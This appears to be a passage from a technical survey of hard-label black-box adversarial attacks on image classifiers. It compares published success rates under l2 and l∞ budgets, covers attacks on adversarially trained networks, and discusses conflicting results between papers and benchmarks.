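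This works badly with thousands of dimensions, so the attack searches over a grid of values, such as 18×18 per colour channel. For l∞, it copies each value into a block of pixels, which leaves the largest change the same. For l2, it treats the values as the strengths of low-frequency waves and applies an inverse Fourier transform, which preserves the l2 length.

This attack tests perturbations within the budget and stops at the first wrong label, without searching for the decision boundary as most hard-label attacks do. Until then every result is the same, so the surrogate model has no slope to follow and only records where the attack has failed. In effect, Bayesian optimisation spreads out the guesses so that the attack doesn't repeat similar ones.

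The table gives untargeted success rates on ImageNet with a limit of 1,000 queries.

| Network | Attack | l∞, ε = 0.05 | l2, ε = 5 | l2, ε = 10 | l2, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bayesian | 67.5% | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Sign-OPT | 10.3% | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Inception v3 | Bayesian | 44.3% | 11.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| Inception v3 | Sign-OPT | 7.5% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
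| VGG16 | Bayesian | 78.5% | 24.0% | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| VGG16 | Sign-OPT | 15.9% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 60.6% |

Here too, which norm looks harder depends on the attack. At the usual budgets of 0.05 in l∞ and 5 in l2, the Bayesian attack succeeded more than three times as often in l∞ as in l2. Sign-OPT did slightly better in l2 on two of the three networks.

The l2 budget of 20 permits every perturbation that the l∞ budget does, since even the corners of the l∞ cube have an l2 length of only 19.4. The l2 problem therefore can't be harder, yet the attack did slightly worse on it, with 66.7% against 67.5% on ResNet-50 and 72.0% against 78.5% on VGG16. The attack searched among waves under the l2 budget and among blocks under the l∞ budget, and the wave search apparently used its larger budget less effectively.

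The blocks probably do well because they produce something close to sign vectors. The l∞ attack draws its first values from a standard normal distribution. If it then clips them to between −0.05 and 0.05, about 96% end up at one of the limits.

Shukla and colleagues also swapped the two mappings on ResNet-50. Using waves instead of blocks reduced the l∞ success rate from 67.5% to 59.2%, and using blocks instead of waves reduced the l2 success rate at a budget of 20 from 66.7% to 59.5%. A small search space works for both norms, though the better mapping differs.

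On CIFAR-10, the group reported only l∞ results. The Bayesian attack succeeded on 70.4% of images at a budget of 0.05, compared with 31.9% for Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks with a budget of 0.1, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 48.9% and Sign-OPT on 3.5%.

On ResNet-50 in l∞, the attack's successful runs averaged 46 queries, so at least three quarters of them must have finished within 200. Later queries brought few further successes, whereas RayS keeps improving for thousands of queries. Trying a handful of well-spread guesses quickly breaks the easier images, but it can't replace a search that uses information about the decision boundary.

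### Hints from a surrogate model

Prior-OPT, the 2025 attack by Ma and colleagues, adds a surrogate's gradient to the ray search of Opt and Sign-OPT. The attacker uses binary search to find the surrogate's boundary distance g along the current ray, but can't differentiate the search, so they hold that distance fixed and differentiate the surrogate's score margin with respect to the direction. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's g, and computing it requires no queries to the target.

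*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* describes how the attack combines this hint with ordinary probes:

1. Make the surrogate's gradient and a set of random directions perpendicular to one another.
2. Test each random direction with one query, as Sign-OPT does, and add up the results.
3. Measure how much g on the target changes along this sum and along the surrogate's gradient, and weight each by its slope.

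A misleading surrogate does limited damage because its gradient gets a weight near zero if moving along it barely changes the target's g. Even a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the target's can save many queries, since Sign-OPT would need about 4,200 probes to match it on a 299×299 image.

The same paper, by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, also introduced ARS-OPT, an accelerated ray search. It keeps a second direction, the momentum, which accumulates earlier gradients. In each round, the attack blends the current direction with the momentum, estimates the gradient at this blend, and uses the estimate to update both. The momentum update multiplies the estimate by a large factor because a sum over a few random directions captures only a small part of the gradient on average. PARS-OPT is the version that uses surrogate models.

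Xu and colleagues prove that, for a smooth and convex g, the remaining error of an idealised version falls in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, while their bound for Sign-OPT falls only as (ln T)/T. But the convexity assumption can't hold here, because lengthening a direction doesn't change its boundary distance, and a smooth function with this property can be convex only where it is constant. Evidence for the acceleration therefore has to come from experiments.

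These are mean l2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception-v4:

| Attack | Additional help | Untargeted: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Targeted: 2,000 queries | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.2 | 8.79 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| Prior-OPT | Two surrogates | 13.4 | 3.12 | 42.6 | 18.0 |
| ARS-OPT | Momentum | 46.6 | 9.30 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| PARS-OPT | Momentum, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.9 | 12.3 |
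| ARS-OPT-S | Momentum, smaller space | 25.0 | 3.92 | 59.2 | 7.38 |

The surrogates helped most in the first few thousand queries. Their benefit faded in targeted attacks, and after 20,000 queries Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT, which had no surrogate. Momentum alone made little difference to untargeted attacks on this network but reduced the final distance in targeted ones by 22%. The smaller search space, with 56×56 values per channel, helped more than momentum for both kinds of attack.

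The surrogate also has to resemble the target. In an untargeted attack on a Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate reached 39.5 after 2,000 queries. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, as a second surrogate reduced this to 18.0.

Both ray-search papers optimise and report l2 distance. The surrogate's gradient could work just as well for an l∞ attack, since the attacker can take its signs, as FGSM does. The gradient seems more useful as a starting direction for a sign search, because a poor estimate makes the attack worse once the search has reached a good corner of the l∞ ball. Momentum blends directions, so it has the same difficulty under l∞ as the mixtures in CGBA and TtBA.

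### Targeted attacks with few queries

Two recent papers focus on the start of a targeted attack, one in l2 and one in l∞. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, observed that methods based on the local boundary waste queries while the image is still deep inside the target class's region. Their attack, TEA, starts from a photograph of the target class and finds its edges with a standard filter. It then moves the smooth areas towards the original image and largely preserves the edges, since these help the classifier recognise the target class. When such a step loses the target label, TEA does the same in small random patches. After 25 failures in a row, it switches to CGBA-H.

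On ResNet-50, TEA's median l2 distance was 73.2 after 100 queries and 48.8 after 400. After 400 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack was at 88.2 and the better version of CGBA at 67.1. TEA needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the initial distance by 60%, while the next-fastest attack needed 845. A distance of 48.8 is almost ten times the usual budget, so TEA's contribution is a better starting point for reducing the distance further.

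TEA suits l2 particularly well because edges cover a small part of most photographs, so leaving large differences there adds little to the l2 length. The l∞ norm is the largest difference anywhere in the image, so it barely shrinks if TEA barely changes the edges.

GuidedRay (2026) optimises and reports l∞. It addresses RayS's failure at targeted attacks, which occurs because most sign vectors never lead to the target class. In GuidedRay's test on 5,000 ImageNet images, a direction made from the signs of the difference between the original image and a photograph of the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time. The rate was 0.5% when the photograph came from another class.

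GuidedRay therefore makes many variations of the target photograph by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or adding noise. For each variation, it takes the signs of the difference from the original image and tests one point in that direction. Once a point receives the target label, GuidedRay switches to RayS's block search. In 55% of ImageNet trials, at least one of 200 varied directions worked, compared with 6% for the directions RayS would test.

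The table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 images per dataset, with a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. Bounce is another attack that uses the boundary's geometry.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2: 1,000 queries | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
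| HopSkipJumpAttack | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

Even with an ImageNet budget of 0.2, four times the usual one, GuidedRay failed on 60% of images. With 30 photographs of the target class instead of one, it succeeded on 77.4% within 5,000 queries. CGBA-H also benefits from extra photographs. Choosing the best of 50 took about 110 queries and shortened the initial l2 distance by more than 30, from about 85.

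Targeted attacks on ImageNet need many queries in both norms. On ResNet-50, CGBA-H's median l2 distance was 5.63 after 15,000 queries and 4.03 after 20,000, so it typically reaches the usual budget of 5 in between. The Sign Flip Attack needed a similar number of queries on the same type of network, under a stricter l∞ budget than usual. The tests used different images, but the results don't suggest that targeted attacks are much harder in l∞.

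## 2020–2026: results on adversarially trained models

On undefended networks, the best l∞ attacks succeed on nearly every image. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the images, so some images no longer have an adversarial example within the budget, and an attack can fail even if its search is good. A white-box attack on the same network gives an estimate of how many successes were possible.

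Adversarial training also leaves attacks less room for error in choosing a direction. If the boundary is flat, a direction with a fraction ρ of the best possible effect reaches it at 1/ρ times the smallest adversarial distance. A direction with a tenth of the best effect is therefore enough when that smallest distance is a tenth of the budget, but when it is nine tenths of the budget, the attack has to get nearly all the important signs right.

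### RayS against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10

Chen and Gu attacked five defended CIFAR-10 networks using 1,000 test images, an l∞ budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. One network was trained with ordinary adversarial training and another with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The table gives the robust accuracy of these two networks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The average boundary distance, a measure the paper introduces, is in brackets.

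| Attack | What it sees | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 85.1% (0.202) | 84.0% (0.196) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 76.8% (0.060) | 71.6% (0.064) |
| RayS | Labels | 54.0% (0.038) | 57.3% (0.040) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Whole model | 50.6% | 56.3% |
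| PGD with a margin loss, 100 steps | Whole model | 51.5% | 55.3% |

On the first network, the white-box attack PGD lowered accuracy by 36.8 percentage points and RayS lowered it by 33.4, about 91% as much. HopSkipJumpAttack achieved 29% of PGD's reduction and Sign-OPT 6%. On TRADES, RayS lowered accuracy 93% as much as the strongest white-box attack. RayS was only 1.2 to 1.3 points behind the score-based Square Attack on both networks, so with enough queries, an attacker on CIFAR-10 lost very little by seeing labels instead of scores, even under an l∞ limit.

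The large gap between RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack was absent on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where both succeeded on nearly every image with a quarter of the queries. HopSkipJumpAttack could succeed there even with a poor direction, because the boundary was usually well inside the budget. On the adversarially trained network, its average distance was about 1.6 times that of RayS, and the boundaries were so close to the budget that this difference made it fail on most of the images on which RayS succeeded. Two attacks can therefore perform similarly on an undefended network even when one is much better at minimising l∞ distance.

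### Average boundary distance

The average boundary distance is the mean l∞ distance from each test image to the closest boundary point the attack finds, including images on which the attack fails to get within the budget. Suppose an attack finds boundary points at distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08 from three images. With a budget of 0.031, it succeeds on the first two, and its successful perturbations average 0.02. The average boundary distance, taken over all three images, is 0.04.

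Boundary distance is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the choice of budget. Robust accuracy shows only whether each image's boundary distance is above or below the budget. PGD and Square Attack, as used here, don't measure boundary distance, because they search for any perturbation within the budget that causes a misclassification, and nearly all the successful ones are close to 0.031 in size.

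Chen and Gu define the measure as the distance to the nearest decision boundary, but an attack can only give an upper bound on that distance. For the same adversarially trained network, Sign-OPT gives an estimate of 0.202 and RayS gives 0.038. Two models can be compared on this measure only if the same attack produced both figures with a similar number of queries.

For RayS, both the distance and the robust accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 iterations. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs 7,167 checks to go through all the block sizes down to single signs, and after that it can only retest the same signs. The remaining gap of a few points between RayS and PGD on the first network is therefore probably due more to a local optimum than to a shortage of queries.

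### A wider gap on ImageNet

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared their Sign Flip Attack with white-box attacks on networks for both datasets. The ImageNet network combines adversarial training with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth its internal features. The hard-label attacks could use up to 100,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates.

| Defence | Dataset | White-box attack | Sign Flip | HopSkipJumpAttack |
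|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.9% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 29.8% | 25.2% |
| Feature denoising | ImageNet | 88.0% | 51.3% | 44.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the Sign Flip Attack succeeded 82% and 88% as often as the white-box attack in two comparisons. On ImageNet, it succeeded 58% as often, a gap of 36.7 percentage points. The paper's text gives this gap as about 31 points, which doesn't match its table. HopSkipJumpAttack also fell further behind the white-box attack on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

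The TRADES results in the Sign Flip and RayS papers are roughly comparable, because PGD succeeded on 34% of the correctly classified images in both. RayS succeeded on 33% with up to 40,000 queries, and the Sign Flip Attack on 30% with up to 100,000. HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate differed more, from 16% in the RayS paper to 25% in the Sign Flip paper, although the higher query limit in the latter may explain much of the difference.

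Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet gap to the large number of pixel values. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image with a fifth of the queries. This number probably matters much more when the attack also needs an accurate direction.

A flat boundary shows how the two combine. Start at a random corner of the l∞ cube and correct the signs one at a time. After testing a given share of the signs, the attack has on average the same share of the best possible effect, because the untested signs cancel out. The number of tests it needs therefore depends on both the image size and the smallest adversarial distance:

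| Smallest distance, as a share of the budget | Tests on CIFAR-10 | Tests on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 307 | about 15,000 |
| 70% | 2,150 | about 105,000 |

Only the last case exceeds the limit of 100,000 queries. Real attacks use fewer queries by flipping neighbouring signs together, but they still need a more detailed sign pattern as the required accuracy rises.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of dimension because the datasets, networks and defences all differ. Testing that effect directly would require training similar networks on the same images at several resolutions. It is also unclear whether more queries would close the gap. Half of the Sign Flip Attack's successes on the ImageNet network came within the first 7,848 queries, and the remaining 92,000 or so produced only the other half. None of these tests has an l2 counterpart, so they show how well hard-label attacks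 do on robust networks under l∞ limits, but not whether they would do better under l2 limits.

### Attacks with 1,000 queries

The DPAttack paper by Liu and colleagues tests newer attacks on adversarially trained WideResNets, with 200 images per dataset and a limit of 1,000 queries. The ImageNet budget is 0.05. These are the success rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 4.5% | 10.5% |
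| TtBA | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| RayS | 20.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack, square size chosen per image | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| DPAttack, fixed square size | 22.5% | 50.5% |

Methods that search over signs again do far better than those that estimate a gradient or a normal direction. Later sign searches have not clearly improved on RayS. Out of 200 images from each dataset, the best version of DPAttack fooled four more than RayS on CIFAR-10 and twelve more on ImageNet, differences that could be due to chance. ADBA roughly halved RayS's median query count on undefended networks, but on adversarially trained ones its success rate was about the same as RayS's.

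The ImageNet success rates are higher than those for CIFAR-10, but this doesn't mean that robust ImageNet networks are easier to attack. The ImageNet network learned to resist perturbations of up to 8/255, or 0.031, and the attacks could use 1.6 times that. Liu and colleagues also varied the budget on this network:

| l∞ budget | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed square size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
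| 0.05 | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 87.0% |

Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.05 increased either attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points, while switching from ADBA to DPAttack increased it by at most 5.5. A success rate on a robust model is therefore hard to interpret without the budget, and the budget used in training is the natural reference point. The comparison includes no white-box attack, so it doesn't show how many of the images on which the attacks failed had an adversarial example within the budget.

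The advantage of DPAttack's frequency-based start also depends on the search that follows it. With 500 queries on the robust ImageNet network, ADBA's block search succeeded on 45.0% of images when it started from the all-ones direction, but on only 28.5% when it started from the frequency-based one. DPAttack's search over runs of equal signs reached 47.0% from the frequency-based start. ADBA's fixed blocks suit the all-ones start because flipping one gives a block with a single sign, whereas flipping a block of a patterned direction only inverts the pattern.

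The reasoning behind the start also holds less well on this network. For brightness, the network still tends to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in an image (correlation 0.70). But for the two colour channels the correlations are −0.17 and −0.41, compared with more than 0.9 on the undefended ResNet-50. This may not matter much, because the network is much less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

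ADBA's success rate was 45.0% at both 500 and 1,000 queries, and the fixed-size version of DPAttack stayed at 50.5%. Much longer attacks may still find more adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, half of the Sign Flip Attack's successes took more than 5,486 queries. Results at 1,000 queries therefore reflect an attack's query efficiency more than the model's robustness.

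Attackers could use surrogate models to save queries, but an ordinary surrogate is of little help against an adversarially trained target. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained in the same way than between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, so an attacker would do better with an adversarially trained surrogate. Other defences leave the network unchanged and monitor incoming queries for groups of very similar images.

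### Defences that only looked robust

The other three networks that Chen and Gu attacked came from newer defences, all of which change how the training images are made. Sensible Adversarial Training stops altering an image once the network gets it wrong. Feature Scattering makes the training perturbations without using the labels. Adversarial Interpolation Training produces both altered images and altered labels. All three had reported better robust accuracy than earlier methods, and under PGD they did look better. RayS reversed the ranking:

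| Training method | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD with a margin loss, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.5% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible | 91.9% | 62.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 72.8% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

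Under 20-step PGD, Adversarial Interpolation was the most robust of the five and ordinary adversarial training was the least. Under RayS, TRADES was the most robust and ordinary adversarial training was second. On Feature Scattering, RayS found 28 points' worth of adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

PGD failed to find perturbations that were within its budget, so these results don't show that labels reveal more than gradients. A white-box attacker can also run RayS, so the true robust accuracy can't be higher than the lowest figure in each row.

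Chen and Gu attribute part of this failure to cross-entropy, the loss that PGD usually tries to increase. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 for two altered images. For the first image, it gives another class 0.39, so a tiny further alteration could change the predicted label. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.60 evenly over nine classes. The loss is the same for both, although the first image is much closer to being an adversarial example.

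A margin loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes, separates these two images. Switching 100-step PGD to this loss lowered Feature Scattering's accuracy from 70.4% to 54.8%, more than half of the way to the 44.5% under RayS. The same switch lowered Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy only from 75.3% to 68.9%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did no better on that model, at 69.0%, so misleading gradients can't be the only problem. Following the scores within the budget also seems to take a search in the wrong direction.

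RayS uses only the distance to the decision boundary, not gradients or scores. Of two points on the boundary, the one closer to the original image is always better, whereas a higher loss doesn't always mean that an image is closer to a wrong label. A defence can distort the scores around an image without moving the boundary, and so without affecting RayS.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in Feature Scattering with a different attack. PGD succeeded on 23.2% of images and the Sign Flip Attack on 52.3%, close to the 23% and 51% implied by the RayS paper. The gap was larger for a network that combined adversarial training with k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the gradient change abruptly. On that network, PGD succeeded on 33.6% of images and the Sign Flip Attack on 74.7%.

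A hard-label attack needs to be strong to work as a check on PGD. On the k-winners-take-all network, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 35.4% of images, barely more than PGD, a difference that would have raised little suspicion. Sign-OPT left all five of Chen and Gu's networks with at least 84% accuracy. A hard-label attack that beats PGD shows that the PGD result is too optimistic, but the defence may still be weak if the attack does worse than PGD.

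Some defences can also disrupt hard-label attacks. Thermometer encoding and bit-depth reduction both round pixel values to a few levels, which makes ordinary gradients useless. A white-box attack that uses a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute gradients succeeded on every image. With up to 50,000 queries, the Sign Flip Attack succeeded on 92.3% of images against thermometer encoding and 91.2% against bit-depth reduction, compared with 13.1% and 8.4% for HopSkipJumpAttack. The size of the changes each attack makes to the pixels probably explains much of this difference. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the gradient from very small changes, most of which disappear in the rounding. A sign flip at the l∞ limit moves a pixel value by twice that limit, which is much more likely to change its rounded level.

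## 2020–2026: where published comparisons agree and conflict

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a new attack and compared it with older ones. Researchers know how to tune their own attack but may run the older ones with unsuitable settings or faulty code. Benchmarks that run many attacks in the same code are a useful check on these comparisons.

### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues put 13 hard-label and 16 score-based attacks into one codebase, BlackboxBench. They ran 630 evaluations of the hard-label attacks, each testing one attack on one network in one of four settings (targeted or untargeted, with an l2 or l∞ limit). The 14 networks, six for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, include five adversarially trained ones. Untargeted attacks could use 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 100,000.

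On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, CISA (Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack; Shi, Han et al., 2022) had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings. CISA first uses a surrogate model to make an adversarial example, then shrinks the perturbation in random steps guided by the surrogate's gradients. It adjusts the size and variance of these steps according to earlier queries. Attacks like RayS lack the surrogate's information, so CISA's lead is better evidence for the value of a surrogate than for the best way to search with labels alone.

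Among the attacks that Zheng and colleagues class as random search, RayS did best in both targeted and untargeted settings. The class is loose, since it includes GeoDA, which estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and RayS itself, which makes no random choices.

The benchmark's results for untargeted l∞ attacks match those in the papers on sign search. When Zheng and colleagues plotted the number of queries each image needed on ResNet-50, the random-search attacks formed a separate group from the gradient-estimation attacks and did better. Opt and Sign-OPT did badly, as they had in the tests by Chen and Gu, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, and by Wang and colleagues.

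Another plot in the benchmark understates how well sign searches do. It tracks untargeted l∞ attacks on ResNet-50 by the mean squared error between the original and altered images, which measures l2 distance. On a 224×224 image, a perturbation at a corner of the l∞ cube has about 21 times the mean squared error of a Gaussian one with the same l∞ norm. RayS and the Sign Flip Attack still reached low errors with few queries, while the errors of Opt and Sign-OPT stayed high.

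Three attacks derived from HopSkipJumpAttack also made good progress in this test. QEBA estimates the gradient in a small space of smooth patterns, NonLinear-BA generates its probes with a neural network, and PSBA searches for the best scale for its probes. All three keep HopSkipJumpAttack's basic cycle, so the cycle can work on ImageNet under l∞.

### The benchmark's budgets

BlackboxBench uses the same l∞ budget for both datasets but different l2 budgets. The last two columns give the l2 lengths of two kinds of perturbation that just fit within the l∞ budget.

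| Dataset | l∞ budget | l2 budget | Corner of the cube | Gaussian-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.66 | about 0.45 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 0.03 | 3 | 11.6 | about 2.5 |

For Gaussian-shaped perturbations, the l∞ limit is more than twice as strict as the l2 limit on CIFAR-10, but the two are nearly equal on ImageNet. For perturbations at corners, the l∞ limit is looser on both datasets.

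Zheng and colleagues tested several budgets, but only for score-based and transfer attacks. Their results show that a large budget can hide most of the differences between attacks. With a budget of 1/255, the best score-based attack succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, every score-based attack reached 100% except the one based on natural evolution strategies, which reached 79%.

They left out hard-label attacks because these start from an adversarial image and shrink the perturbation, so in their view a budget does not apply in the same way. This reason is weak because a single run of such an attack produces a distance for each image, and those distances give the success rate at every budget.

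### Comparing results across papers

*Back in Black* collects published results for 20 black-box attacks, seven of them hard-label, without rerunning them. It notes that new papers often do not compare their attack with other leading ones. It also proposes a framework that states the threat model behind each success rate (what the attacker knows and which limits apply), so readers can see which results are comparable.

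This rules out many bad comparisons, such as setting a targeted l2 result beside an untargeted l∞ one. But two papers can use the same threat model and still disagree because their code or settings differ. The largest conflict in this literature is of that kind. It concerns untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, under l∞:

| Tests by | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 5,000 | Median distance 0.017 |
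| Rahmati and colleagues (GeoDA) | 5,000 | Median distance 0.031 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues (Sign Flip) | 20,000 | 96.1% within 0.031 |
| Chen and Gu (RayS) | 10,000 | 19.9% within 0.05 |
| Liu and colleagues (DPAttack) | 5,000 | 21.0% within 0.05 |

A median of 0.017 or 0.031 means that more than half the images were within 0.05 after 5,000 queries. Chen and Gu allowed twice as many queries and found less than half that share of images within 0.05. The 96.1% result used more queries than theirs, but under a much tighter perturbation budget.

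In both tests with low success rates, the attack quickly broke the easiest images and then almost stopped making progress. Half of the successes came within 183 queries in Chen and Gu's test and within about 150 in the test by Liu and colleagues. In Liu's test, raising the limit from 500 queries to 5,000 increased the success rate only from 20.5% to 21.0%.

### Images, networks and starting points

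The choice of images can't explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues used 200 images, so a success rate near 21% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of sampling by drawing five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class in each set. Individual images varied widely in difficulty, but the overall results hardly changed between sets and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

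The papers may have used different ResNet-50 weights, and that difference can double the number of queries an attack needs. But RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images in Chen and Gu's test and on every image in Liu and colleagues' test. Nearly all the images therefore had adversarial examples within the budget, and HopSkipJumpAttack failed to find them.

The starting point also seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues ran Bounce, another attack that estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, from two kinds of starting point. After 5,000 queries, it had succeeded on 19.0% of images with one kind and 22.5% with the other, stalling at about the same level as HopSkipJumpAttack.

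Image size is a more promising explanation. In Chen and Gu's tests, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 image but on fewer than a quarter of ImageNet images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop within ImageNet, where its success rate fell from 96.1% on ResNet-50 to 19.4% on Inception v3. Inception v3 normally takes 299×299 images, which have 1.8 times as many pixel values as 224×224 images. The other attacks in that test lost only 6 to 10 percentage points between the two networks, so Inception v3 was not much harder to attack in general.

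Larger images are not necessarily harder to attack under l∞, though. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that attacks with a fixed l∞ budget did worse on the small ones. This makes sense because the attacker can change every value by the full budget, and a larger image has more values. The experiment is imperfect because the networks had to classify images at unusual sizes, but it suggests that HopSkipJumpAttack's drop comes from how the attack searches large images.

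### Can rounding explain the drop?

None of these results identifies the fault, but HopSkipJumpAttack's formulas suggest one possibility. Its probe distance ρ is the current distance to the original image divided by d, so a typical pixel value changes by

ρ/√d = distance / d^1.5.

The l∞ version uses the l∞ distance in this formula, which is much smaller than the l2 distance of the same perturbation. The table shows the effect at distances typical of the start of an attack.

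| Dataset and norm | Distance | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 0.3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ImageNet, l2 | 50 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 0.3 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the program also stores the image in single precision, a change of 5 × 10⁻⁹ to a value in that range is lost to rounding. Most of each probe is then lost, so the labels give little information about the gradient. A program that stores the image in double precision keeps part of the signal, because some values still round differently after the change. Two programs that use the same formulas could therefore give very different results.

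Rounding would affect only the l∞ version on large images, where Chen and Gu's success rates collapsed. On Inception v3 the changes are smaller still, by a factor of 2.4. That fits the direction of the drop in the Sign Flip paper but doesn't explain why it was so sudden. Rounding is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require running the same code at both precisions. If it is right, l∞ looked harder in these tests because of a numerical detail in one attack.

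### The DPAttack paper's tests in both norms

Rounding can't explain all the low scores in the DPAttack paper, because HopSkipJumpAttack also improved little with more queries on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05, and its success rate rose only from 46.5% after 500 queries to 53.5% after 4,000. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 and measured a success rate of 87.1% after 2,000 queries, with a stricter budget of 0.031.

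The paper tests the same ImageNet networks under l2 and l∞, which helps locate the problem. The budgets are 5 for l2 and 0.05 for l∞. The table gives success rates for DPAttack with a square size chosen per image and for Bounce from a random start.

| Network | Attack | l∞: 1,000 queries | l∞: 5,000 | l2: 1,000 | l2: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 20.5% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
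| ResNet-50 | Bounce | 18.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | DPAttack | 97.5% | 100% | 44.5% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.0% | 16.0% | 11.5% | 29.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Bounce | 14.5% | 12.0% | 20.5% | 54.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | DPAttack | 92.5% | 99.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% |

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack also stalled under l2, at a lower success rate than under l∞. The HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA and CGBA papers report much better l2 results for the attack on ResNet-50, with median distances of at most 4.01 after 5,000 queries. With those medians, more than half the images should have met the budget of 5, compared with 10.0% here.

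The Tangent Attack uses the same gradient estimate as HopSkipJumpAttack, so comparing the two provides another check. In the CGBA paper, they had almost identical medians on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, just under 3.8. In the l2 test by Liu and colleagues, Tangent succeeded on 61.5% of images and HopSkipJumpAttack on 10.0%. A gap that large probably comes from differences in the settings or the code.

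Liu and colleagues do report tuning the number of probes per gradient estimate for HopSkipJumpAttack, Bounce and Tangent. With the usual 100 probes, these attacks can't succeed within a limit of fewer than 100 queries. Fewer probes allow an earlier first step but give a worse estimate, which can stop the attack once it gets closer to the original image. This could explain the stall, but only if the tuning suited Tangent much better, because Tangent was tuned in the same way and kept improving.

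CGBA also did worse than expected, succeeding on 34.0% of ResNet-50 images after 5,000 queries, although its own paper reports a median l2 distance of 1.44 at that point. Tangent's 61.5% success rate, however, is consistent with its published median. The l2 results in the DPAttack paper are therefore a poor guide to how well HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA can do, but they are not all wrong.

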